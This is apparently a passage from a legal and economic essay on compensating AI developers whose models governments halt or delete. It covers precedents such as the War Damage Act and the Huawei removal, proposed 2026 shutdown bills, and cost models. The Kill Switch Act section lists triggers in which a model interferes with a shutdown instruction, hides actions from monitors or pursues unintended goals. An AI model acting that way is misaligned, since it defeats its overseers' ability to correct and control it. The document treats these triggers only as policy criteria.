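MacDermot attacked the distinction between planned demolition and battle damage with three examples. If a commander blew up a factory to block enemy tanks, the owner would get nothing, but if the purpose was to stop the enemy from using the factory, the owner would get full compensation. If the commander planted explosives and waited for the enemy to move in, the owner would probably get nothing again. These are good objections, and similar ones would arise if an AI law paid for deleting weights as a precaution but not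 for deleting them during an attack.

Burmah Oil's group claimed more than £31 million before interest, and eight other companies claimed about £8 million. The claims totaled about £84 million with simple interest and nearly £160 million with compound interest. Another member of Parliament said that Burmah Oil was really seeking no more than £30 million.

MacDermot argued that paying the companies in full would be unfair to others who had suffered in the war. A war widow had to live on whatever pension the country could afford, while shareholders would receive the full value of their property. He also said that nobody had relied on the law when the installations were destroyed, since the commander was thinking about the enemy, not compensation.

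Opponents mainly objected to changing the law after the companies had won. The government cited a 1920 act that had ended legal claims from the First World War, but a speaker in the House of Lords noted that the act had also created a compensation scheme, according to Hansard. The Lords voted to remove the retroactive part of the bill. Hansard records MacDermot asking the Commons in May 1965 to restore it, and the government succeeded.

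The *War Damage Act 1965*, which became law on 2 June 1965, abolished any right at common law (judge-made law) to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully damages or destroys during a war, or when one is about to break out. It applied to damage "before or after the passing of this Act". No court had yet awarded Burmah Oil any money, although people often describe the act as cancelling its award. The House of Lords had ruled only on a preliminary point, and the companies still had to prove their facts and losses.

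The act applies only to war and only to damage or destruction, so it wouldn't block a claim over a model that ministers had deleted in peacetime. It also doesn't affect compensation under other statutes.

The US Congress couldn't do the same to a Fifth Amendment claim, because an ordinary law can't remove a constitutional right. It could more easily repeal a promise of payment that existed only in statute, at least for future orders. An AI company that relied on such a promise when it built a data centre would be taking a political risk as well as a commercial one. In Europe, a developer with an established claim could argue that the claim itself was a possession under A1P1.

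### "With or without compensation"

Britain's current emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, neither requires nor rules out compensation. Ministers can make emergency regulations that allow officials to requisition, confiscate or destroy property "with or without compensation". The regulations can also ban "other specified activities", which could include running an AI model. The act doesn't mention compensation for people affected by such a ban, though ministers could choose to provide it.

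Several checks limit this power. An emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. A cyberattack that disrupted the supply of money or electricity could qualify. The need for new rules must be urgent, and their effect must be in proportion to the danger. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them. Even with approval, they lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

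Ministers must also declare that the emergency regulations are compatible with the rights in the European Convention, and they can't use the regulations to amend the Human Rights Act. A court can therefore strike down a confiscation that puts an excessive burden on the owner. Ministers would find it much harder to justify paying nothing if they seized a model's weights than if they only stopped the model's use for a few weeks.

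An open clause, which leaves compensation to ministers' discretion, lets a government adapt payments to an emergency nobody foresaw. But a company doesn't know in advance whether it will receive anything, and those ministers also have to find the money.

### Cattle and telephone masts

In 2001 British officials slaughtered huge numbers of farm animals to stop an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, including healthy animals near infected farms as well as sick ones. The government had to pay the owners for both. The law set the payment at a sick animal's value just before it caught the disease, or a healthy animal's value just before slaughter.

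That rule for sick animals was generous, because an infected cow has little or no market value. The fish farmers in *Booker Aquaculture*, by contrast, received nothing for their diseased fish. An AI law could take either approach, valuing a model as if nobody had discovered the danger or at what a buyer who knew about the danger would pay.

Farmers generally couldn't claim the profits they lost while their farms stood empty. The government also banned farmers from moving livestock and closed footpaths across much of the countryside. The closures hurt hotels and other businesses that depended on visitors, and these businesses had no similar right to compensation. A separate scheme paid for some animals that farmers couldn't feed or sell because of the movement ban, but it covered the animals the government disposed of rather than losses from the ban itself.

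The removal of Chinese telecoms equipment fits the pattern less well. The United States decided that equipment from Huawei and ZTE was a security risk and required some telephone companies to remove it. Congress created a fund to reimburse smaller companies for removing, replacing and destroying it. The government didn't want to use the equipment, so it was reimbursing companies for complying with a ban.

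The first round of funding was too small to cover the approved claims, so the Federal Communications Commission, which ran the programme, could pay each company only part of its costs until Congress provided more. The programme covered the cost of replacing equipment but not any profits companies lost.

Britain also ordered its telephone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks, but it gave them several years to do the work and had them pay for it themselves. Both governments were worried about the same supplier, so the danger doesn't explain why only the United States created a fund. The American fund helped mainly small and rural companies, some of which might otherwise have cut off their customers. Britain's order fell mostly on large national operators that could spread the cost over time.

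The leading AI developers look more like the British operators. A legislature that followed the American example might compensate a start-up or hospital that had to replace a halted model, but leave Anthropic or OpenAI to bear its own losses.

### How well does the pattern hold?

The pattern is strongest when the government uses property. Every statute discussed here that lets the government occupy or run someone's property requires payment, except the Civil Contingencies Act, which only allows for it.

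Governments have paid for some property they destroyed or ordered destroyed, but not all. Britain paid for slaughtered cattle and for some wartime demolition at home, but it passed a law to avoid paying for oil installations destroyed in Burma. Bump stock owners in the United States and fish owners in Scotland received nothing when officials made them destroy their property. A deletion order may therefore not bring a developer payment, even though it is more drastic than a suspension.

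Governments sometimes pay for losses from a bare ban, but this is uncommon. Canada's emergency law covers loss from any measure taken under it, while the American secrecy law, the British air traffic law and the Huawei fund each cover a narrow group. In the narrow schemes, the government still needed cooperation from the people it was restricting. It wanted inventors to keep applying for patents, air traffic companies to obey instructions at once and rural telephone companies to stay open. These laws come from only three countries, so they don't establish how often legislatures in general choose to pay.

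The table compares the main statutes. Where a statute provides no payment, an owner may still have a claim under a constitution or the European Convention.

| Statute | Government act covered | Payment rule | Who sets the amount | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies Act (Canada) | Anything done under a declared emergency | Reasonable compensation, which regulations may cap | Minister | Assessor, who is a Federal Court judge |
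| Communications Act, section 706 (US) | Use or control of a station | Just compensation, but probably none for closure | President | Owner takes 75% and sues for more |
| Atomic Energy Act, section 108 (US) | Recapture of material or forced operation of a plant | Just compensation, but none for a suspended licence | Nuclear regulator | Owner takes 75% and sues for more |
| Invention Secrecy Act (US) | Secrecy order or government use | Compensation for proven damage or use | Agency that asked for secrecy | Court of Federal Claims or district court |
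| Emergency economic powers and export control acts (US) | Sanctions and export restrictions | None | Nobody | No appeal on payment |
| Defense Production Act (US) | Priority for government orders | Payment for goods, but none for stopping work | Usually the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Transport Act 2000 (UK) | Certain air traffic directions | Compensation for direct loss | Company and minister, by agreement | Separate procedure if they disagree |
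| Compensation (Defence) Act 1939 (UK) | Possession, requisition, acquisition or work on land | Rent, hire or price under set formulas | Owner and government, by agreement | Tribunal |
| War Damage Act 1965 (UK) | Lawful damage or destruction in war | No common-law compensation | Nobody | None |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (UK) | Requisition, confiscation or destruction | Ministers may choose whether to pay | Depends on the regulations | Depends on the regulations; human rights challenge possible |

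## What do AI shutdown bills say about payment?

Members of the US Congress introduced two bills in July 2026 that would let officials switch off an AI model. Neither includes a payment clause, so a developer halted under either one would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment for compensation. In Britain, a proposed amendment to a cyber security bill mentions compensation but excludes businesses that simply obey an emergency shutdown order.

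### Two American bills

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917. It covers companies that sell access to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. That means one of the following:

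- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model's unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a model hides a capability, intention or action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary could then order the company to cut off some or all users, or to shut the model down. None of the measures on the bill's list stops a training run. The order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill sets no time limit and no procedure for ending it. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order within 60 days.

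A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic took in about nine times that much each day in the third quarter of 2026, so a large developer could in theory earn more by leaving its best model on and paying the fine. The Secretary could then ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) in the US House. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce act before any harm occurred if a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

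An order under section 8 can stop a developer from training a model, releasing it or using it internally. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and it lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, so the two together could halt a model for up to 135 days. The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

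The FRONTIER Act also has rules that could shorten a halt. Each order must state what would end it, and the Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions or the danger passes. A developer under a provisional order can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify it. These rules would reduce a developer's losses, but section 8 provides no money for the rest.

Neither bill's shutdown power protects the developer from customers who sue because the model has stopped working, whereas the Defense Production Act would. The FRONTIER Act does shield the private organisations that assess models' safety from most lawsuits over later disasters.

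### Would these orders be takings?

A full order under the FRONTIER Act would leave a developer with fewer uses of its property than an ordinary sales ban does. The traders in *Allard* could still keep and display their artefacts, but a developer that can't run its model even internally has no comparable use left. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. That would make it harder for the government to argue that the developer can move its customers to a closely related model.

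The time limits help the government, because under *Tahoe-Sierra* a judge considers a property's whole life, not just the months of a ban. If the Secretary kept renewing an order, the developer could cite the government's concession in *Arkansas Game and Fish* about repeated short measures, but the government would answer that each renewal rested on new evidence.

An order under the Kill Switch Act looks less like a taking at first, because the developer must preserve the model's weights and can probably keep training new models. But the government would find it harder to plead public necessity. *TrinCo* requires an imminent danger, and a covered incident may already be over. The Secretary could order a shutdown because a model once hid an action from a monitor, even if it harmed nobody, but a court might not consider that an emergency. A finding of imminent catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER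 Act would fit the necessity defence much better, if the evidence supported it.

The Kill Switch Act could lead to a separate claim under *Cedar Point*, because the Secretary must verify that the company has obeyed and may send inspectors to its premises to do so.

Either law would also weaken claims over models trained after it took effect, for the same reason that Monsanto lost its claim over data it submitted after 1978.

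### Does silence leave a Tucker Act claim?

The Tucker Act remedy probably remains available under both bills. In *Preseault v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1990), a case about turning disused railway lines into trails, the Supreme Court held that a statute removes this remedy only if Congress clearly intended it to. Neither bill mentions the Tucker Act, and leaving out a payment clause does not clearly show that Congress intended to block constitutional claims.

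The government's best argument would be that a detailed review procedure can replace a Tucker Act suit. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in 2013, in its first decision about the Horne family's raisins. The farm statute had its own procedure for such disputes, the Court held, so the family could raise the taking there instead of suing separately for compensation. In *Alpine PCS v. United States* (2018), the Federal Circuit similarly held that a company that had lost its wireless licences couldn't bring a takings claim in the Court of Federal Claims, because it could have challenged the loss before the communications regulator and then in the D.C. Circuit.

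The Kill Switch Act also sends disputes to the agency and then to the D.C. Circuit, so government lawyers would surely cite *Alpine*. A developer could answer that cancelling a shutdown order doesn't pay for the weeks when the model was off, and that under *First English* an owner who proves a taking is entitled to payment for that period. This is a good answer, but a sentence in the bill preserving Tucker Act claims would avoid years of argument.

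The FRONTIER Act gives the federal district court in Washington exclusive power over lawsuits that seek to review or block an emergency order. A developer claiming compensation accepts the order and asks the government to pay for it, so the claim does neither. The bill also preserves claims that section 8 itself violates the Constitution. That clause is less useful to a developer seeking money, who usually objects to the government's failure to pay rather than to the law's validity.

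Apart from those constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final order. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days without issuing a final one, the developer might never get a ruling on whether it was lawful. A suit for compensation could then be the only practical way to bring the halt before a judge.

### The exclusivity clause

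Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by using Section 8. If they used another law for that purpose, their order would be unenforceable. The developer could ask a court to declare the order invalid or block it, but the bill doesn't provide for damages.

This clause would help a developer get its model back. If the Commerce Department repeated its June 2026 order under the export rules and cited an imminent catastrophic risk, the developer could point to a specific statutory prohibition, which it would otherwise struggle to find.

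But the same prohibition could leave the developer without compensation, because under *Darby* an order that violates an explicit prohibition usually isn't a taking. A developer might therefore win an injunction in the first week but have no claim for the days before the judge ruled.

The clause applies only when officials rely on an imminent catastrophic risk. If they cited a lesser danger, they could still use export law, and a developer might have a better chance of compensation under *Darby*.

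The two bills also conflict. Another statute can authorise a halt for imminent catastrophic risk only if it expressly refers to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both as introduced, a developer could challenge some shutdown orders under the Kill Switch Act as unauthorised, but would face the same difficulty over compensation.

### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The criticized terms covered when officials could act, who could evaluate models and which state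 laws would survive, not payment.

A hearing before the halt would protect a developer from losing sales because of an order that no evidence supports. But a developer that lost the hearing would struggle to win compensation later, because a judge would already have found the danger imminent.

### The British amendment

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules for companies that run essential services and the computer systems behind them. Labour MP Alex Sobel, supported by 11 others from several parties, proposed an amendment to the bill, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026). It would have allowed regulations letting a minister shut down a data centre, or an AI system it runs, in an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this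 posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services.

The amendment, printed in full in Hansard's record of the debate, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), allows the High Court to make "any order it thinks fit", including "ordering compensation". It gives no formula or cap, so a judge would decide whether to award compensation and how much.

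However, a business could apply to the High Court for this money only if officials had closed the premises or turned off the systems because they believed someone had broken the amendment's rules or might be about to. Those rules would require data centres to install shutdown equipment and hold emergency exercises, and failing to do so would be a crime. The right to apply does not cover the minister's main power to order a shutdown in an emergency.

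An operator that followed every rule and shut down its data centre when told to would therefore have no claim under the amendment, while one that officials suspected of breaking the rules could ask for compensation. The sponsors may not have intended this. The law-abiding operator could still argue under the Human Rights Act that the shutdown put an excessive burden on it.

The amendment also refers to an "operator or provider" without defining "provider". A company that runs its own data centre could apply, but it is less certain whether a developer that rents computers in someone else's data centre could.

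The House of Commons debated the bill on 16 June 2026. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records votes on only three amendments, none of them Sobel's, and all three failed. The bill then passed without a vote and went to the House of Lords. In September, the government rejected calls for a last-resort shutdown power and said the country "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026).

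The government later proposed a milder AI amendment of its own. Ministers tabled it on 19 October to help them learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that the bill was still before Parliament on 16 November, with a major vote eight days away.

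### Stopping the customers instead

A government can also halt part of a developer's business by giving orders to its customers. The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a British government proposal in the Lords for such a power. A minister could forbid providers of essential services to use a particular supplier's products if that use might endanger national security. The supplier could be foreign, so the power could apply to a hospital that uses an American AI model. The minister would normally have to consult the customer and the supplier, but could skip this for security reasons.

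The clauses that create the power don't provide compensation for the customer or the developer. The customer would be in much the same position as the British telephone companies that had to remove Huawei equipment at their own expense. Like Bank Mellat, the developer could claim under A1P1 for its lost goodwill even though the minister had addressed the order to other organisations.

### ControlAI's draft

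ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, worked with Sobel on his amendment, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The group has also drafted a much stricter law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. It would ban AI systems able to overpower or evade the government, including the armed forces and police, and restrict work that might lead to them.

The draft contains no compensation clause and no special right of appeal. It would let a minister issue an emergency direction when a model's skill at something like hacking approached a level that threatened national security, even if the developer had broken no rule. The direction could last six months, and the minister could renew it repeatedly after giving Parliament reasons. The minister would have to consider the effect on the developer's lawful business and whether a milder measure would work.

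A law-abiding developer halted in this way would have a better claim under A1P1 than most of the businesses that have lost at the European Court of Human Rights. The government could still argue that the direction only controls how the developer uses its property. The ordinary courts could review the direction, and whether it struck a fair balance might depend on how willing they were to examine the evidence.

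ControlAI's draft treats convicted developers much more harshly. A court must confiscate anything relevant to the crime, including model weights, training data and computers, and must normally have it destroyed. The draft makes no exception for property that belongs to someone else, so a cloud company that rented chips to the developer could lose them without payment, even if it knew nothing about the crime. The company could cite *Andonoski*, the Strasbourg case in which the state confiscated a car because of someone else's crime.

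Sobel has also proposed a ban on superintelligence. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government said a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

### How the proposals compare

The drafters have explained why they want shutdown powers but have said little about their choices on payment. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act covers the hearings, time limits and penalties but doesn't mention compensation. The statement attached to Sobel's amendment says only that the government should be able to intervene when AI causes an emergency. It gives no reason for letting the High Court award money, or for limiting those awards to enforcement action.

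| Proposal | When officials could act | Time limit | Review | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act (US) | After a covered incident | None | Homeland Security Secretary; D.C. Circuit | None |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Hearing at the Commerce Department; federal district court, usually only after a final order | None |
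| Sobel amendment (UK) | AI emergency that poses a catastrophic risk | None | High Court, for enforcement action | High Court may order it, for enforcement action only |
| ControlAI draft, emergency directions (UK) | A model's dangerous skills threaten national security | Six months, renewable | No special appeal | None |

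## Should an AI emergency law compensate developers?

Congress could promise halted developers more compensation than the Fifth Amendment requires, because the Constitution sets only a minimum. Legal scholars and economists have argued for decades about when such promises do good, mostly in disputes over land for roads and airports. They disagree about what fairness requires and how payment changes the behaviour of investors and officials.

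### Who should bear the cost of safety?

Supporters of payment usually begin with *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). A Maine shipbuilder failed to finish some boats for the US Navy, and the government took over the hulls. The shipbuilder still owed its suppliers money, and they had liens on the hulls (legal rights to recover the debt from the hulls' value) but couldn't enforce them against the government. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the liens and owed the suppliers compensation. The Court explained, in a passage quoted in the Texas Law Review article *Uncompensated Takings*, that the takings clause stops government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the whole public should bear.

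A halt order can similarly benefit everyone who might have suffered a cyberattack at the expense of one company's shareholders. But the suppliers in *Armstrong* had done nothing to cause the navy's problem, whereas a developer made the model that worries officials. The principle supports compensation most strongly when officials stop a safe model for some other reason, such as saving electricity, and least when the company's own choices made the model dangerous. The June 2026 order falls somewhere in between, if Anthropic is right that other models on sale could write the same attack code.

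*Uncompensated Takings* argues that when a community takes someone's property, its payment makes the transfer of ownership legitimate, which money from a private insurer can't do. But the article accepts that governments needn't pay for every burden a change in the law creates. Its argument supports paying for model weights that officials seize, but gives much less support for paying a developer that keeps its weights and can't use them.

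In 1967 the legal scholar Frank Michelman proposed comparing two costs. Demoralisation costs arise when losers go unpaid, and include the distress of the losers and their sympathisers and the production lost when people who fear the same treatment work or invest less. Settlement costs are the time and effort needed to agree on compensation. Michelman thought a government should go ahead with a measure only if its net benefits exceed the smaller of these costs, and should compensate losers only if settlement costs are lower than demoralisation costs.

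Suppose a halt would bring net benefits of $500 million, and settling the developer's claim would cost $50 million in legal and expert fees. The government should halt the model either way, but it should pay the developer if leaving it unpaid would cause $200 million in demoralisation, and not if it would cause only $20 million. An unexplained order against one company would probably alarm other investors much more than a general rule with published reasons.

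In *Transition Policy*, the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow (2003) calls arguments based on investors' expectations circular, because laws often change and investors know it. If an AI law plainly ruled out compensation, investors could allow for that from the start. Some of the investment they withheld would have gone to dangerous projects, which the law is meant to discourage. Michelman's argument is still useful where a halt is unpredictable for bad reasons, such as an official's whim, because developers can't plan for that.

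Michelman also suggested a fairness test that doesn't require adding up costs. Refusing to pay is fair if the loser ought to be able to see that a consistent practice of refusing would, in the long run, be less risky for those in its position than one of paying. An AI developer might accept unpaid emergency halts because a disaster caused by a rival could lead to a ban on the whole industry. It could hardly accept a practice that let officials halt one company's model and leave equally dangerous ones on sale.

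### Would the bill make officials more careful?

Officials may impose too many losses on private owners if the government doesn't have to compensate them. Economists call this fiscal illusion, because those losses don't appear in the government's budget. If the government had to pay for each halt, officials might look harder for a cheaper measure, such as a filter that blocks only the dangerous requests.

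The law professor Daryl Levinson challenged this reasoning in 2000. A factory that must pay $1,000 for its pollution will stop polluting if it earns less than that from it. But Levinson argued that officials respond to votes, not dollars, so forcing a government to pay may not deter it in the same way and could have perverse results. *Uncompensated Takings* cites evidence that governments respond more to political incentives than to fiscal ones.

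His point is stronger because the Treasury's permanent fund pays takings awards, so a department that wrongly halted a model would normally keep its whole budget. Supporters of payment can answer that a billion-dollar award would still lead to bad headlines and hostile questions in Congress. They could also have the law require the department to pay part of the award.

But compensation that makes officials hesitate to issue weak orders may also make them hesitate to issue good ones. Serkin (2006) argues that this is a particular problem for local governments, which are risk-averse and may fail to act for fear of one large judgment. He proposes reducing the compensation they owe. If Levinson is right, compensation is less likely to make officials too cautious, but also less likely to discipline them. Supporters of compensation therefore can't easily cite its discipline as a benefit while dismissing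 the risk of excessive caution.

Hesitation could be very costly in an AI emergency. Suppose a halt costs a developer $300 million and might prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. The halt is worthwhile if the chance of preventing the disaster is above 0.3%. An official whose department must pay the $300 million, and who would get little credit for preventing a disaster, may wait for much stronger evidence.

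A law could deter officials from unjustified halts without compensating developers. Heller and Krier, in *Deterrence and Distribution in the Law of Takings*, argue that there are sometimes good reasons to make a government pay when it regulates property, but not to give the money to each owner. Congress could, for example, charge a department for an unjustified halt and put the money into AI safety testing. The department would have a reason to be careful, but the developer would still bear its loss, so this wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks fairness requires compensating the developer.

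Preventing corruption is another reason to pay owners directly. Abraham Bell and Gideon Parchomovsky argue in *The Hidden Function of Takings Compensation* that compensation limits politicians' ability to profit from takings. An AI company threatened with a halt without compensation would give up a lot to avoid it, perhaps by making campaign donations or providing cheap services to an official's friends. A company that expected full compensation would have less to fear. Requiring officials to give public reasons for a halt and courts to review it quickly would also make such threats less effective, and would cost taxpayers far less.

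### Would developers report more dangers?

An emergency law depends on information that developers hold. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the companies design the tests, interpret the results and have strong financial reasons to keep their models running. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the company's critical threshold for cyber abilities. It paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet tighter security controls. If such a report could lead to a halt costing billions without compensation, the next developer might test less thoroughly or describe its results more vaguely.

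Legislators can require reports instead of paying for them. California and New York have passed laws that make developers report critical safety incidents and penalise those that don't. These duties work less well for dangers a company hasn't looked for, so compensation could still encourage more careful testing.

Generous payment could also encourage false alarms. Suppose a developer has spent $8 billion on a model that turns out to be worth only $3 billion. If the law repaid development costs, a halt would leave the company $5 billion better off, and it would have good reason to exaggerate the model's dangers.

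The argument about compliance is more convincing. A statute could remove a developer's incentive to wait for a binding order by paying the same compensation for complying with a written emergency request. Heavy fines might make a company obey an order just as quickly, but they can't make it act on a request it is free to refuse.

### A project that should not go ahead

The main economic objection is that compensation changes what developers build. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) studied this problem for landowners in *The Taking of Land*. They found that if the government's decision to take land doesn't depend on how the owner uses it, paying nothing is efficient and full compensation is not, because an owner who expects full compensation has no reason to avoid putting up a building that a new road will soon destroy.

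Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, extended this reasoning to legal change in general. He argued that uncertainty about government action resembles other uncertainty in many ways, and that governments normally leave other uncertainty to the market. In a later paper, he compares compensation to flood relief. If the state covers flood losses, people build too much on flood plains. Kaplow applies the same logic to a ban on a product that turns out to be harmful. The prospect of a ban without compensation discourages investment in products that might be harmful, and he considers that effect desirable.

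Suppose a model would cost $8 billion to develop and earn $11 billion if officials allow it. There is a 30% chance that it will prove too dangerous to use. Officials would then halt it for good, and it would be worth nothing. In billions of dollars, the developer's expected profit is:

- with no payment, (0.7 × 11) − 8 = −0.3
- with market value paid, (0.7 × 11) + (0.3 × 11) − 8 = 3
- with development costs repaid, (0.7 × 11) + (0.3 × 8) − 8 = 2.1

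A developer that expects no compensation will drop the project, and it should, because the project destroys $0.3 billion in value on average. Paying the developer either the model's market value, meaning what it would have been worth if officials had allowed it, or its development costs makes the project profitable for the developer without making it more useful. Taxpayers would pay an average of $3.3 billion if the law covers market value and $2.4 billion if it covers development costs.

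Payment can also discourage safety work. Suppose the developer could cut the chance of a halt from 30% to 10% by spending another $0.5 billion on safety. The project would then be worth building, with an average gain of $1.4 billion. The table shows the developer's expected profit under each rule, including one that caps payment at $2 billion.

| Payment rule | Without the safety work | With the safety work | Gain from the safety work |
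|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | −$0.3 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Payment capped at $2 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.3 billion |
| All development costs repaid | $2.1 billion | $2.25 billion | $0.15 billion |
| Market value paid | $3 billion | $2.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |

A developer certain of receiving market value if halted would make more money by skipping the safety work. If it were certain only of getting its costs back, it would gain so little from the work that it might not bother. A low cap on compensation preserves most of the incentive to do the work, although it still makes the riskier version of the project slightly profitable.

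Kaplow thinks efficiency can require a government to do more than refuse compensation. If a product was harmful all along, making the company pay for harm it caused before the ban gives it a reason to investigate the danger early. On this view, the developer of a dangerous model might owe money after a halt instead of receiving it.

### Where the economic argument is weaker

Kaplow's basic analysis assumes that the government's policy is correct, which in the example means that officials halt only dangerous models. Suppose half of the halts would be mistakes, so the model has only a 15% chance of being dangerous. If officials made no mistakes, the project would be worth (0.85 × 11) − 8 = $1.35 billion on average, but the risk of a mistaken order would stop the developer from building it.

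Paying market value only after mistaken orders would restore the developer's expected profit to $1.35 billion. But the payment wouldn't switch a safe model back on. Unless officials also corrected their mistakes or made fewer of them, the developer would still spend $8 billion on a model with a 30% chance of sitting idle. A quick appeal can therefore do more good than a large payment several years later.

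Blume and colleagues also found exceptions. Neither full nor zero compensation is generally efficient if owners can influence the government's decision through their investments. An AI developer, for example, might rush to build its model into hospitals and banks so that officials would be afraid to switch it off, and paying nothing would strengthen its incentive to do so. Blume and colleagues added that fiscal illusion, in which officials ignore private losses, might justify some compensation because it also leads to bad decisions.

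Other economists have questioned whether compensation distorts investment. In *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, Miceli (2007) modelled landowners who authorise how much land the government may acquire, and found that they invest efficiently whatever the compensation rule. This result is hard to apply to AI, because the few AI developers don't decide how many models the government may halt and would pay only a small share of the taxes that fund compensation.

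*Uncompensated Takings* argues that the inefficiency from compensating landowners is probably negligible. This is easy to believe about ordinary houses, since few owners estimate the chance of losing their home to a motorway before they renovate the kitchen. It is less convincing for a developer that tests its own models for dangerous abilities and employs people to follow proposed legislation, because that developer could estimate its chance of a halt and would have billions of dollars at stake.

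Compensation can also work as insurance for people who can't bear a large loss. Kaplow regards big companies with many shareholders as close to indifferent to risk, because investors can spread their money across many companies. *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action* (Kaplow, 1989) uses a formal model and finds government relief inefficient even when private insurance itself makes people less careful.

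Masur and Nash (2010) are more favourable to public relief because they think private insurers can't price the risk of legal change. An insurer covering AI halts would have very little past data and only a few large customers. This is a reasonable case for helping a start-up with one model, but a much weaker one for paying Anthropic or OpenAI.

### How large could the payments be?

If officials stopped all of Anthropic's models for 135 days, the longest halt the FRONTIER Act allows without a renewal, the company would lose about $25 billion in sales at its third-quarter rate. It would lose much less in profit. A permanent ban on frontier models could destroy much of the value of several companies.

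A large payment isn't necessarily wasteful, because the halt causes the loss whether shareholders or taxpayers bear it, and a halt that prevents a catastrophe may be worth far more than it costs. But governments have to raise the money through taxes or borrowing, and legislators might refuse to pass an emergency law that sets no limit on compensation. Shareholders also collected the profits while the model was running, so it isn't obvious that taxpayers should cover the losses.

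### What could the law pay for?

A legislature can choose to compensate developers for only part of their losses. Suppose a developer loses $285 million in profit during a short halt and spends another $15 million to comply, for example by guarding the weights and running extra tests. The table shows what it would receive under several designs.

| Design | If the order was justified | If the order was mistaken |
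|---|---|---|
| No payment | $0 | $0 |
| Payment only for wrongful or mistaken orders | $0 | $300 million |
| Repayment of compliance costs | $15 million | $15 million |
| Full payment with a $100 million cap | $100 million | $100 million |
| Industry pool covering the full loss | $300 million, from other developers | $300 million, from other developers |

**No payment** is the simplest design and gives developers the strongest reason to avoid danger. Legislators can still reduce losses by limiting the orders. Perez proposes no compensation, but under his plan emergency orders would have to include reasons and conditions for restarting, and would expire soon unless officials showed a fresh need for them. Affected companies would get a prompt review. These safeguards would help a careful developer without rewarding a reckless one, but they wouldn't repay a company for the weeks it lost to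 a mistaken order.

**Payment only for wrongful or mistaken orders** would cover those weeks. A wrongful order breaks the law, while a mistaken order is lawful on the evidence officials have but later proves unnecessary. American courts use a similar rule in private lawsuits, where a company that obtains a preliminary injunction must normally put up money to cover the other side's losses if the injunction proves unjustified. The federal government is exempt from this requirement.

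It may be hard to tell whether a halt was a mistake. If the halt works, no disaster happens, and the developer can say there was never any danger. A law could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to preserve the weights so that independent experts can test the model later. The law should also treat an order as justified if the developer had to fix a real fault before restarting. Otherwise, a developer could repair a dangerous model and cite the repaired version as proof that officials had overreacted.

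**Repayment of direct costs**, if limited to the cost of complying, is cheap to administer because the developer will have invoices, and it does little to encourage risky projects. Repaying the whole cost of development would have all the problems in the investment example.

**A cap on compensation** keeps the government's bill predictable and leaves a large developer with most of its risk. The right level would depend on the company. A payment of $100 million might save a start-up, but Anthropic takes in more than that every day. Instead of setting a fixed amount, legislators could cap payments at a share of a company's costs or compensate only smaller companies.

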